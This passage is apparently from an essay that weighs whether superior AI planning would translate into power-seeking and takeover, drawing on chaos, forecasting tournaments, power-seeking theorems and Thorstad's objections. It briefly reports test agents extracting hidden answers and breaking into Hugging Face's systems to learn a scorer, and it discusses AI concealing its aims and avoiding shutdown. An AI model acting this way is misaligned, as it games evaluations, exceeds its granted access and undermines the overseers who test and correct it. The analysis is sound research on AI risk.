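Neither METR's tasks nor OpenAI's involve an opponent who studies the agent and changes tactics. The robots and Cicero faced people who could adapt but had little chance to. Cicero's opponents didn't know it was an AI, and the professionals who played Ace were meeting it for the first time. One of them, Shiomi, played a second session three weeks later. Ace won 75% of their matches in the first session and all of them in the second.

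## Whether better planning helps when the future is hard to predict

A table tennis rally lasts seconds, and most of METR's computer tasks take a person less than a working day. A plan to build a company or win power in a country can take years, and in that time chance events and other people's decisions may matter more than anything the planner could calculate. So a critic can accept that programs play chess far better than people and still expect a superintelligence to have little advantage at long-term planning.

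### Barak and Edelman's argument

Barak and Edelman, two computer scientists, made a case for this view in 2022. They divide work by how soon someone can judge the result. Designing a bridge or writing a program is short-term work, because other people can test the product on its own merits. Setting a company's strategy is long-term work, because nobody can assess a strategy with confidence before carrying it out. They expect AI to surpass people at much short-term work. But they argue that more information processing helps less as the horizon lengthens, because uncertainty accumulates and large societies contain many people who are hard to predict. Beyond some horizon, they argue, the most sophisticated forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb. They call systems with this property "chaotic", though they don't mean this in the full mathematical sense.

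Barak and Edelman also argue that an AI trying to take control would face people who have AI engineers and analysts of their own. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI staff, and one made up entirely of AI. An AI adviser in the first firm might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the executive could follow the reasoning. An AI chief executive would have a real advantage only if it found strategies that nobody can explain briefly, like a queen sacrifice whose only justification is a huge tree of moves and replies. The firm would have to follow such a strategy on trust for years. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies succeed in the real world.

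They add that long-term planners may be hard to train. If each step of a plan has, say, a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, only 0.6% of 100-step attempts reach a reward that a program could learn from.

A commenter on the essay objects that an AI needs only one long-term strategy with a large advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such strategy. The objection is fair to their title, where they say that AI "won't" take over in this way, but in the essay they claim only that their conclusions are more likely true than false. Another commenter doubts the division of labour, since mathematicians pursue some programmes for decades while many companies plan no further than the next quarter.

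Barak and Edelman's main evidence comes from weather forecasts and Swedish army tests. Weather forecasts have improved greatly, but their accuracy still falls sharply as they extend further ahead, and heavy computation helps most over days to weeks. The forecasts are good evidence about the atmosphere but weaker evidence about leaders, because leaders can influence a company far more than forecasters can influence a storm.

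The Swedish figures are average scores on the army's entrance tests for men who went on to various occupations:

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Yearly earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
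| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675,000 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. The table rules that out, but it doesn't show that intelligence is of little use to leaders. Among chief executives, both scores and pay rise with the size of the firm. Boards and voters mostly don't select leaders by academic results, as medical schools do with students. The head of a large firm can also hire economists and lawyers, so the executive's own score understates how much analysis goes into a decision. And all eight groups lie within one standard deviation of each other, so the table is very little evidence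 about a system far outside the human range.

### What chaos costs a forecaster

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a temperature forecast doubles every day, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 10 degrees. If the error doubles every *d* days, starts at *e* and becomes too large at *E*, the forecast lasts

*d* × log₂(*E* / *e*) days.

A starting error of 0.01 degrees allows a forecast of about ten days. Instruments a thousand times more accurate extend that to about twenty days, because the error doubles about once a day and has to double ten more times to reach the same size. Instruments a million times more accurate extend it to about thirty. This limit is different from intractability, because a faster computer can search more of a game tree but can't supply missing measurements.

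Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, apply this to a mind with unlimited computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. They write that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the local climate record. On a related page, Heninger (2023) analyzes pinball, where the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a round bumper. An error the size of an atom therefore becomes as large as the bumper after 12 bounces, and a thousandfold better measurement extends the prediction by only about four bounces.

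Chaos still leaves some things predictable. Nobody can forecast London's weather for a given day next July, but the month will almost certainly be warmer on average than January. Heninger and Johnson note that in messier systems even such averages can shift unpredictably. They think it likely that some important aspects of human behaviour are unpredictable in principle, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to control a person precisely over a long period. But they say it is still unknown how far chaos in single neurons affects the behaviour of a whole brain, so this part of their case is a conjecture.

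### Steering without predicting

Professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flipper, so it seldom goes near the bumpers. Heninger himself describes this technique as a way of avoiding chaos. Commenters on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, the version of his page on the forum LessWrong, reply that this technique defeats his conclusion. One of them quotes Gwern's claim that professionals can play for days without losing a ball and stop mainly because they are tired. The limit Heninger calculates on how many bounces a player can foresee doesn't limit the player's score.

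A planner may need very little foresight if it can frequently observe and correct errors. Suppose a robot balances a broom whose tilt doubles every tenth of a second. Without correction, a tilt of 0.1 degrees grows to more than 50 degrees in nine tenths of a second. If the robot measures the tilt to within 0.1 degrees every tenth of a second and cancels what it measures, the tilt stays below about 0.2 degrees as long as the robot keeps doing this. One of the pinball commenters gives the real example of fusion reactors, where fast control systems hold a plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. The same commenter argues that fast control, accurate prediction and powerful intervention can partly replace one another.

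But feedback comes more slowly from institutions than from brooms. A government may wait years to see what a school reform has done, while opponents may be working to undo it. An AI with few resources would also have few ways to intervene. Steering is therefore a good answer to Barak and Edelman when an agent has quick feedback and real influence, but not when success depends on a single plan whose results arrive years later.

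A chess engine can win without predicting the game far ahead. Suppose it guesses its opponent's next move correctly half the time. It will foresee the next ten replies only about once in 1,000 attempts, so it hardly ever knows what the board will look like by then. It can still win nearly every game, because it looks for moves that are good against all the likely replies and searches again after each reply. Poker programs also win without being able to predict the next card. Barak and Edelman could answer that a chess engine sees the whole position and usually has to consider only a few dozen legal moves, while an executive has neither advantage. The games show that decisive superiority doesn't always require accurate long-range prediction, but they don't show how often it does outside games.

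A planner can also avoid depending on what it can't predict, as a commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* points out. Suppose an election could have ten equally likely results. If a planner whose plan works for only one result finds another plan that works for seven, its chance of success rises from 10% to 70%, even though it can't forecast the election any better.

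Small advantages in short-term prediction can also add up, as they do over a long chess match. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a developer at Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on events. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so luck probably contributed. FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, made a more ordinary 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio.

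Barak and Edelman accept that AI will be very good at short-term work, and this last reply builds on that. A ten-year struggle consists of many shorter contests, and the gains from them can compound. People with equally good short-term AI could win those contests as well. The outcome might then depend more on which side has the better AI in the first year than on who can foresee events ten years ahead.

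### Forecasting tournaments

In an early study of political experts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that their predictions became less accurate the further ahead they looked, and approached random guessing at three to five years. Barak and Edelman quote his later advice to concentrate on moderately difficult questions, because simple rules are enough for the easiest questions and nothing beats chance on the hardest. But more skilled forecasters can make useful predictions further ahead. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters, the people with the best records, could distinguish events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

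In 2026, AI systems roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* covers dataset questions, which ask about future values in series such as economic statistics and share prices, and market questions, which come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. In July, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the median superforecaster on market questions, and the institute found no statistically significant difference between its overall accuracy and the superforecasters' (p = 0.41).

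The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how those people would have done on newer questions. It says this estimate becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, but its *Not So Fast* is right that a two-year-old human baseline is a weak basis for claiming parity. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that most of the questions with known answers are dataset questions over the shortest horizons.

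Tournaments in which people and machines forecast the same new events avoid the problem of old forecasts. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The questions had a horizon of about four months and included whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres and how much Brent crude would cost. The winning AI's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. However, the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

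A separate Metaculus series compares a team of the best bots with professional forecasters. Metaculus (2026) lists science, technology, health, geopolitics and AI among its subjects. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's scores, where zero means equal performance:

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
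| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference is far too small to show that the ten professionals were better as a group (p = 0.94), but four of them each beat every bot.

The machines seem to have caught up mostly by doing more research. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with Preseen, says that an AI agent can do in half an hour what would take the author a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. This is the kind of short-term advantage that Barak and Edelman expected. None of these results tests their claim about longer horizons, which would require measuring whether the difference between AI and human accuracy shrinks as the horizon grows.

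### What the tournaments leave out

A planner mainly needs conditional forecasts, which are predictions of what will happen if it takes a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute still consider AI systems worse than top superforecasters at such questions. The institute is now studying forecasts of cause and effect in Freeciv, a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. This method requires an exact simulator, which a planner in the real world does not have.

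Forecasts over decades are almost untested. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's system gives a 7% probability that respiratory infections in the US will halve by 2040, a forecast nobody can check for years. The longest study the article mentions covers 25 years, but all the forecasters were human. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, warns that habits that work over short periods may fail over long ones. For example, forecasters may learn from short-term questions that things change more slowly than people expect, but that lesson could mislead them about the next thirty years.

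Tournament questions are also public and have clear criteria for deciding the answer. A forecaster doesn't have to hide a plan, and the people the question is about aren't changing their behaviour to defeat that forecaster. An AI seeking power would have to predict rivals who keep secrets and respond to what it does, and good scores on questions about oil prices and data-centre laws don't show that it could.

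### How close people are to the limit

AI systems may have caught up with the best human forecasters because both are near the limit of what anyone can know about these events. A 2010 study of sports results and box-office revenue gives this some support, since prediction markets had only 3–6% less error than simple statistical models. Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sport is a poor guide to politics because leagues deliberately match teams closely to keep games uncertain. He gives AI about a 70% chance of going far beyond top human forecasters.

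Alexander also makes three rough guesses at how much better forecasts could get. Suppose a market puts an event at 50% and the event then happens. On average, the best possible forecaster would have put it at 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the guess. The highest figure assumes that the best chess players are about three pawns short of perfect play. Three pawns may be too low, since Leela has beaten Hikaru Nakamura in fast games after starting without a rook. Nobody knows whether chess is a good model for politics, however.

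In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that predicting further ahead can require exponentially more measurements, and that this probably applies to societies as well as weather. But he points out that a limit on prediction doesn't mean people are close to it. He describes expertise as recognising familiar situations and mentally simulating unfamiliar ones. In one of his examples, a firefighter ordered his crew out of a house just before the floor collapsed. He didn't know that the fire was in the basement, but the room was too hot and too quiet for an ordinary kitchen fire. Sotala concludes that AI could improve substantially on people at both recognition and simulation.

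Sotala's account also suggests where that improvement would be hardest. He cites a 1992 review by James Shanteau in which chess masters, accountants and weather forecasters perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts perform badly. The successful groups tend to repeat similar tasks and find out quickly whether they were right. So people may be bad at long-term political prediction because they get too little feedback, and not because the events are unpredictable. That would leave room for a better forecaster, but an AI would have the same shortage of feedback. It could make up for some of this by practising on past events. Forecasting companies already do this by giving a system only the information available before an event and letting it make the forecast repeatedly. A person can't practise the same way, because they would remember how the event turned out.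 But historical records contain only the decisions people made, so this practice can't show the AI what would have happened if it had acted differently.

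## From strong play to power-seeking in the open world

Stockfish is far stronger than any human chess player, but it only chooses chess moves. So even if approximate planning is enough to outplay people in the open world, an AI might never use that ability to gain power over them.

### Why many goals might lead to power

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in 2012, gave the usual reason for expecting AI to seek power in the open world. An AI trying to cure a disease would benefit from having more computers, having more money and not being switched off, and so would an AI trying to prove a theorem. Because these things help with so many goals, Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them, whatever their final goals. Philosophers call this claim instrumental convergence.

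The claim supports a longer argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a leading version by Joe Carlsmith. In that version, people will have the means and strong incentives to build powerful AI agents by 2070, but agents with acceptable goals will be much harder to build than agents that only look acceptable. Some of the unacceptable agents will seek power over people, and this will permanently disempower humanity. Game evidence bears mainly on whether agents would succeed if they sought power, and much less on whether they would seek it.

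*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) turned part of the argument into a theorem. It defines the power of a state as how well an agent acting optimally could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose every final state has a random value between 0 and 1, and the agent picks the best one it can reach and stays there. An agent that can reach only one state, such as being switched off, gets 1/2 on average. With two states to choose from, it gets 2/3, and with *n* states, *n* / (*n* + 1).

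The theorem compares two actions. If the first leaves the agent with a copy of every option that the second would leave, then under certain conditions the first is optimal for "most" reward functions. A simplified game of Pac-Man illustrates what "most" means. Its three possible endings are being killed by a ghost, reaching a cherry and reaching an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Death is the best ending in two of them and a fruit is best in the other four, so most assignments favour staying alive. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents that care about the long run would tend to avoid being shut down.

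Turner and colleagues also state the limits of their result. It covers only finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, assumes optimal behaviour, and treats all shufflings of a reward function alike, although designers try to choose good rewards. In one of their small examples, the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn goals. They also don't include opponents in the theorem, and they write that they don't yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take it from others.

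### Agents that are not optimal

The theorem assumes optimal decisions, so it does not cover chess programs, none of which play optimally, or a bounded superintelligence. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings, such as the reward function, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. Suppose that each setting that leads to death in Pac-Man has two shuffled versions that lead to survival, and that no two of these settings share a version. Then at least twice as many settings lead to survival as to death, however the program makes its decisions.

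Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. If a planner's reward depends only on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps, most reward functions will make it leave the first room, because far more screens are possible outside it. But an early learning program called DQN never found its way out, so no reward function could make it leave. A program able to explore three more rooms could fetch a sword as well as the key in the first room. It would stay in the first room if the key was worth more and leave if the sword was, so swapping the two values would redirect it. They speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, and that sufficiently capable ones will produce agents that seek power in the real world.

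This removes the objection that only a perfect planner would seek power. But the condition is so weak that it also covers a procedure that picks a final screen at random and goes there. That procedure nearly always leaves the first room too, although it has no goal that leaving would serve. The result therefore describes where agents end up when most possible outcomes lie in one direction, but doesn't establish that they value power or would fight anyone for it.

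### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that the power-seeking argument requires a much stronger claim than instrumental convergence usually provides. It requires that many AIs would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI could likewise find power useful without doing everything it could to get it.

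His best objection to the theorem is a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either this is an easy solution to the danger, or a sensible agent would see that all these states amount to much the same thing. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent would do. That number also depends on the modeller, who can represent shutdown as one state or a thousand.

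Thorstad makes a related point about shuffled values, using his own as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If blackmail and murder are added to the list of possible actions, many more shufflings favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one, because his values came from his upbringing and not from shuffling. An AI's values likewise come from training. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that the theorems assume almost nothing about the designers. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that with so few assumptions only a handful of aims are convergent, including keeping options open and leaving less to chance. Gallow also argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

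Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that AI systems understand morality too well to go badly wrong. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answers in conversation are weak evidence of how it will act while working on a task. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden answers during its tests, and a model that capable could presumably have explained why this was cheating.

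The objections show that we can't use the theorem to estimate how likely an AI is to seek power. They weaken the informal argument less when an agent's goal is known. If a company trains an AI to increase its profits, we can see without counting reward functions that money and customers would help. How far the AI would go to get them depends on what else its training has led it to value, and we can't determine that from the theorem or the record of game programs.

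### What options cost a bounded agent

The theorem assumes that the agent always knows how best to use its options. For a bounded agent, examining an option takes time and computation, so having many options might be a burden.

Turner and colleagues discuss an extreme case in an appendix. From one position, half of an astronomically large number of actions lead to outcome 1 and the other half to outcome 2. From another position, one action leads to outcome 3, one to outcome 4, and all the rest to outcome 5. A perfect planner has more power in the second position because it can choose among three outcomes instead of two. An agent that has to learn by trial and error would almost certainly never find the actions that lead to outcomes 3 and 4, so in practice it can choose between two outcomes from the first position and can reach only one from the second. Similarly, people don't have the power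 to win a lottery just because one of the tickets they could choose would win.

Even when options are easy to find, examining them can take more effort than it is worth. Suppose again that options have random values between 0 and 1, and that examining each one reduces the agent's payoff by 0.01. An agent that decides in advance how many to examine does best with nine. The best of nine is worth 0.9 on average, which leaves 0.81 after subtracting 0.09 for examining them. The best of a hundred is worth 0.99 on average, but examining them all would subtract 1.00. An agent with a thousand options therefore gains nothing from the other 991.

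Game programs suggest an answer, since a policy network like AlphaZero's lets a program discard most moves with very little computation. Suppose the agent in the example had such a network, which could pick out the best hundred of its thousand options, without ranking them, for the same effort as one examination. The agent would then need to examine only two of those hundred and would keep about 0.94. With a good filter, extra options are worth having even though the agent never examines most of them.

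But although the filter takes little computation to use, training it takes a lot. AlphaZero trained its filter on millions of practice games, and the rules supplied a complete list of moves to judge. Filters also discard good options, as AlphaGo's did with Lee Sedol's winning move. An agent in the open world would have learned filters for familiar kinds of choices, but they would be least reliable for strategies that nobody has tried. Some options also have drawbacks besides the computation they take, such as the money needed to buy a factory or the enemies made by seizing one.

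Evaluating options takes computation, so a bounded agent has reason to be selective about them, but not to avoid having them.

### Material and mobility as stand-ins for search

Intractability may even give an agent an extra reason to gather options. A chess program that can't search to the end of the game has to estimate who is winning from things it can measure. Shannon's illustrative evaluation function compares the two sides' pieces, pawn weaknesses and number of legal moves. A pawn is worth 1 point and each legal move is worth 0.1, so having ten more legal moves than the opponent makes up for a missing pawn.

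The number of legal moves, or mobility, measures options directly. In the same year, Slater (1950), in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, checked how well it predicts results, using games from seven master tournaments and matches. Among 380 games in which neither side was ahead in material after 20 moves, the player with more legal moves tended to do better. Slater scored a White win as +1, a draw as 0 and a Black win as −1, and put the mobility difference on a scale from −1 to +1. The average result was then roughly

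0.086 + 1.658 × (mobility difference).

A difference of 0.1 in White's favour gives 0.25, nearly the 0.27 White averaged when a pawn ahead at that stage.

The prediction was still poor for individual games. On Slater's measure of error, sorting games at random produced 89 points of error per hundred games. Using mobility reduced this to 63, and adding material reduced it to 55. Some of the remaining error was unavoidable, because players often failed to win positions they should have won. The figures don't prove that mobility causes wins, since a stronger player may get both more mobility and better results. Slater speculated that greater mobility might be an advantage in many other contests, "from draughts to war", but he offered no data on them.

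A perfect chess player would have no use for material or mobility, because it would know the result of every position. A real player does well to collect options because it can't calculate which of them it will need, even though its goal is fixed and known. This makes the argument from stand-ins different from the theorem of Turner and colleagues, which averages over many possible goals. A traveller who doesn't know which of two trains to catch is in a similar position. A ticket for one train costs £100, and a flexible ticket costs £130. With perfect foresight, the traveller would buy the right £100 ticket. But a traveller who has to guess will be wrong half the time and need a second ticket, at an average cost of £150, so the flexible ticket is the better buy.

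Programs can also develop such stand-ins on their own. *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* notes that DeepMind examined AlphaZero's network and found quantities much like those people use, including the difference in material. AlphaZero had learned only from the results of its own games. OpenAI Five's designers deliberately added a stand-in by rewarding the program for collecting resources.

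None of this shows that a program would seek resources outside its game. AlphaZero's evaluations favor material and mobility because they help it win at chess, and it readily sacrifices pawns to restrict its opponent's moves. Better planning can also reduce the need for such proxies on the same problem, because a planner that looks further ahead has less to estimate.

Thorstad describes a more relevant experiment, in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. In new surroundings with plenty of keys, the agent collected keys and ignored the chests, treating the means as an end. Thorstad replies that this was a very simple system, and that any current language model could explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. He is probably right that capable systems will make this error less often. But a general agent trained on long tasks may have good reason to value money, access and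 computing power throughout its training, and researchers would have to test whether it keeps seeking them when they no longer serve the task.

### What would have to hold outside games

For strong play to lead to a successful bid for power, at least six other things would have to be true. Evidence from games is relevant to some of them.

| Premise | What a game provides | What game evidence contributes |
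|---|---|---|
| **Goal:** the AI has a goal that great power would serve | Designers set the goal of winning | Almost nothing |
| **Access:** the AI can take actions that matter | A complete list of legal moves | Almost nothing, since no program has had to obtain the right to move |
| **Starting resources:** it has enough to begin with | Equal forces or a fixed handicap | Some. Skill can make up for a missing piece, but not for an arbitrarily small army |
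| **Opponents:** it can outplay the people and AIs that resist it | Usually one opponent, who follows the same rules | A good deal, though the attacks on KataGo show that a large advantage can fail |
| **Feedback:** it finds out in time whether its plan is working | A new position after every move, and free practice | Some. Learned models can replace exact rules, but so far mostly in games with fixed rules |
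| **Secrecy:** it can hide its aims for as long as it needs to | Everyone knows that the program is trying to win | A little. Poker programs hide their cards but not their purpose |

Games provide the least evidence about the factor that matters most, the AI's goal. An engine rated 4,000 is no more likely to pursue money than one rated 2,000. In one respect, secrecy is also harder outside games than it has been for any poker program, because an AI's developer may be able to come close to reading its thoughts and testing a thousand copies of it in the same situation. A poker player can't do either to an opponent. Even Cicero's success at Diplomacy owed little to deception.

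Multiplying separate probabilities for the six premises would give a misleading answer, because the premises aren't independent. If each had a 70% chance of being true, multiplying would give about a 12% chance that all six hold. An AI that was very good at persuading people might gain access, money and secrecy together, and one that people discovered early might lose all three. Carlsmith handles this by making each step in his argument conditional on the earlier ones.

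### Whether richer settings favour the stronger mind

Sanders inferred from chess that superintelligence would be powerful but recognisable. In Sanders's example, a superintelligence asked to design a fusion power plant would start from known approaches, run imperfect simulations and then do experiments, as people do, only more efficiently. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, replied under the post that chess is too simple to be a good guide. He argued that a superintelligence can't beat a short program at noughts and crosses, but modern Russia could easily conquer the 11th-century world. He places chess between these cases, much closer to noughts and crosses. He thinks the weaker mind is at a greater disadvantage in domains that are more complicated and less well understood.

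Another commenter answered that returns to intelligence might instead diminish sooner in a complicated domain. Modern Russia would arrive with its whole economy and army, so its victory wouldn't be due to knowledge alone. Two hundred people with 21st-century knowledge and no equipment might not conquer anything. This is a flaw in Yudkowsky's example, but it doesn't show that returns do diminish. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives a reason to expect diminishing returns in research, where the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.

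Evidence from games partly supports each side. Go has a much larger game tree than chess, but the same increase in computing power has come with nearly the same rating gain in both, and with about twice that gain in Hex on small boards. So richer games don't reliably give a larger gain for each step of improvement. They do usually leave room for more steps, since programs soon reach perfect play in noughts and crosses but may still be far from it in Go. Games with published rules can't test the part of Yudkowsky's claim that concerns poorly understood domains.

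The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the most sceptical position in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world, and argue that people can stay in control by limiting the power they give to AI systems. They also expect few real-world tasks to leave as much room above human performance as chess does. For example, they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. In the 2026 forecasting tournaments, AI systems had not clearly passed the best human forecasters, which is compatible with the first prediction. Barak and Edelman reach a similar conclusion by arguing that the long term is unpredictable, while Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on institutions, which can restrict what an AI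 may do however well it plans.

Their position therefore depends on those restrictions working. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test's scorer worked. The incident shows that agents pursuing a narrow goal can gain access nobody meant them to have, but not that these agents sought lasting power or could have kept it against people trying to stop them.
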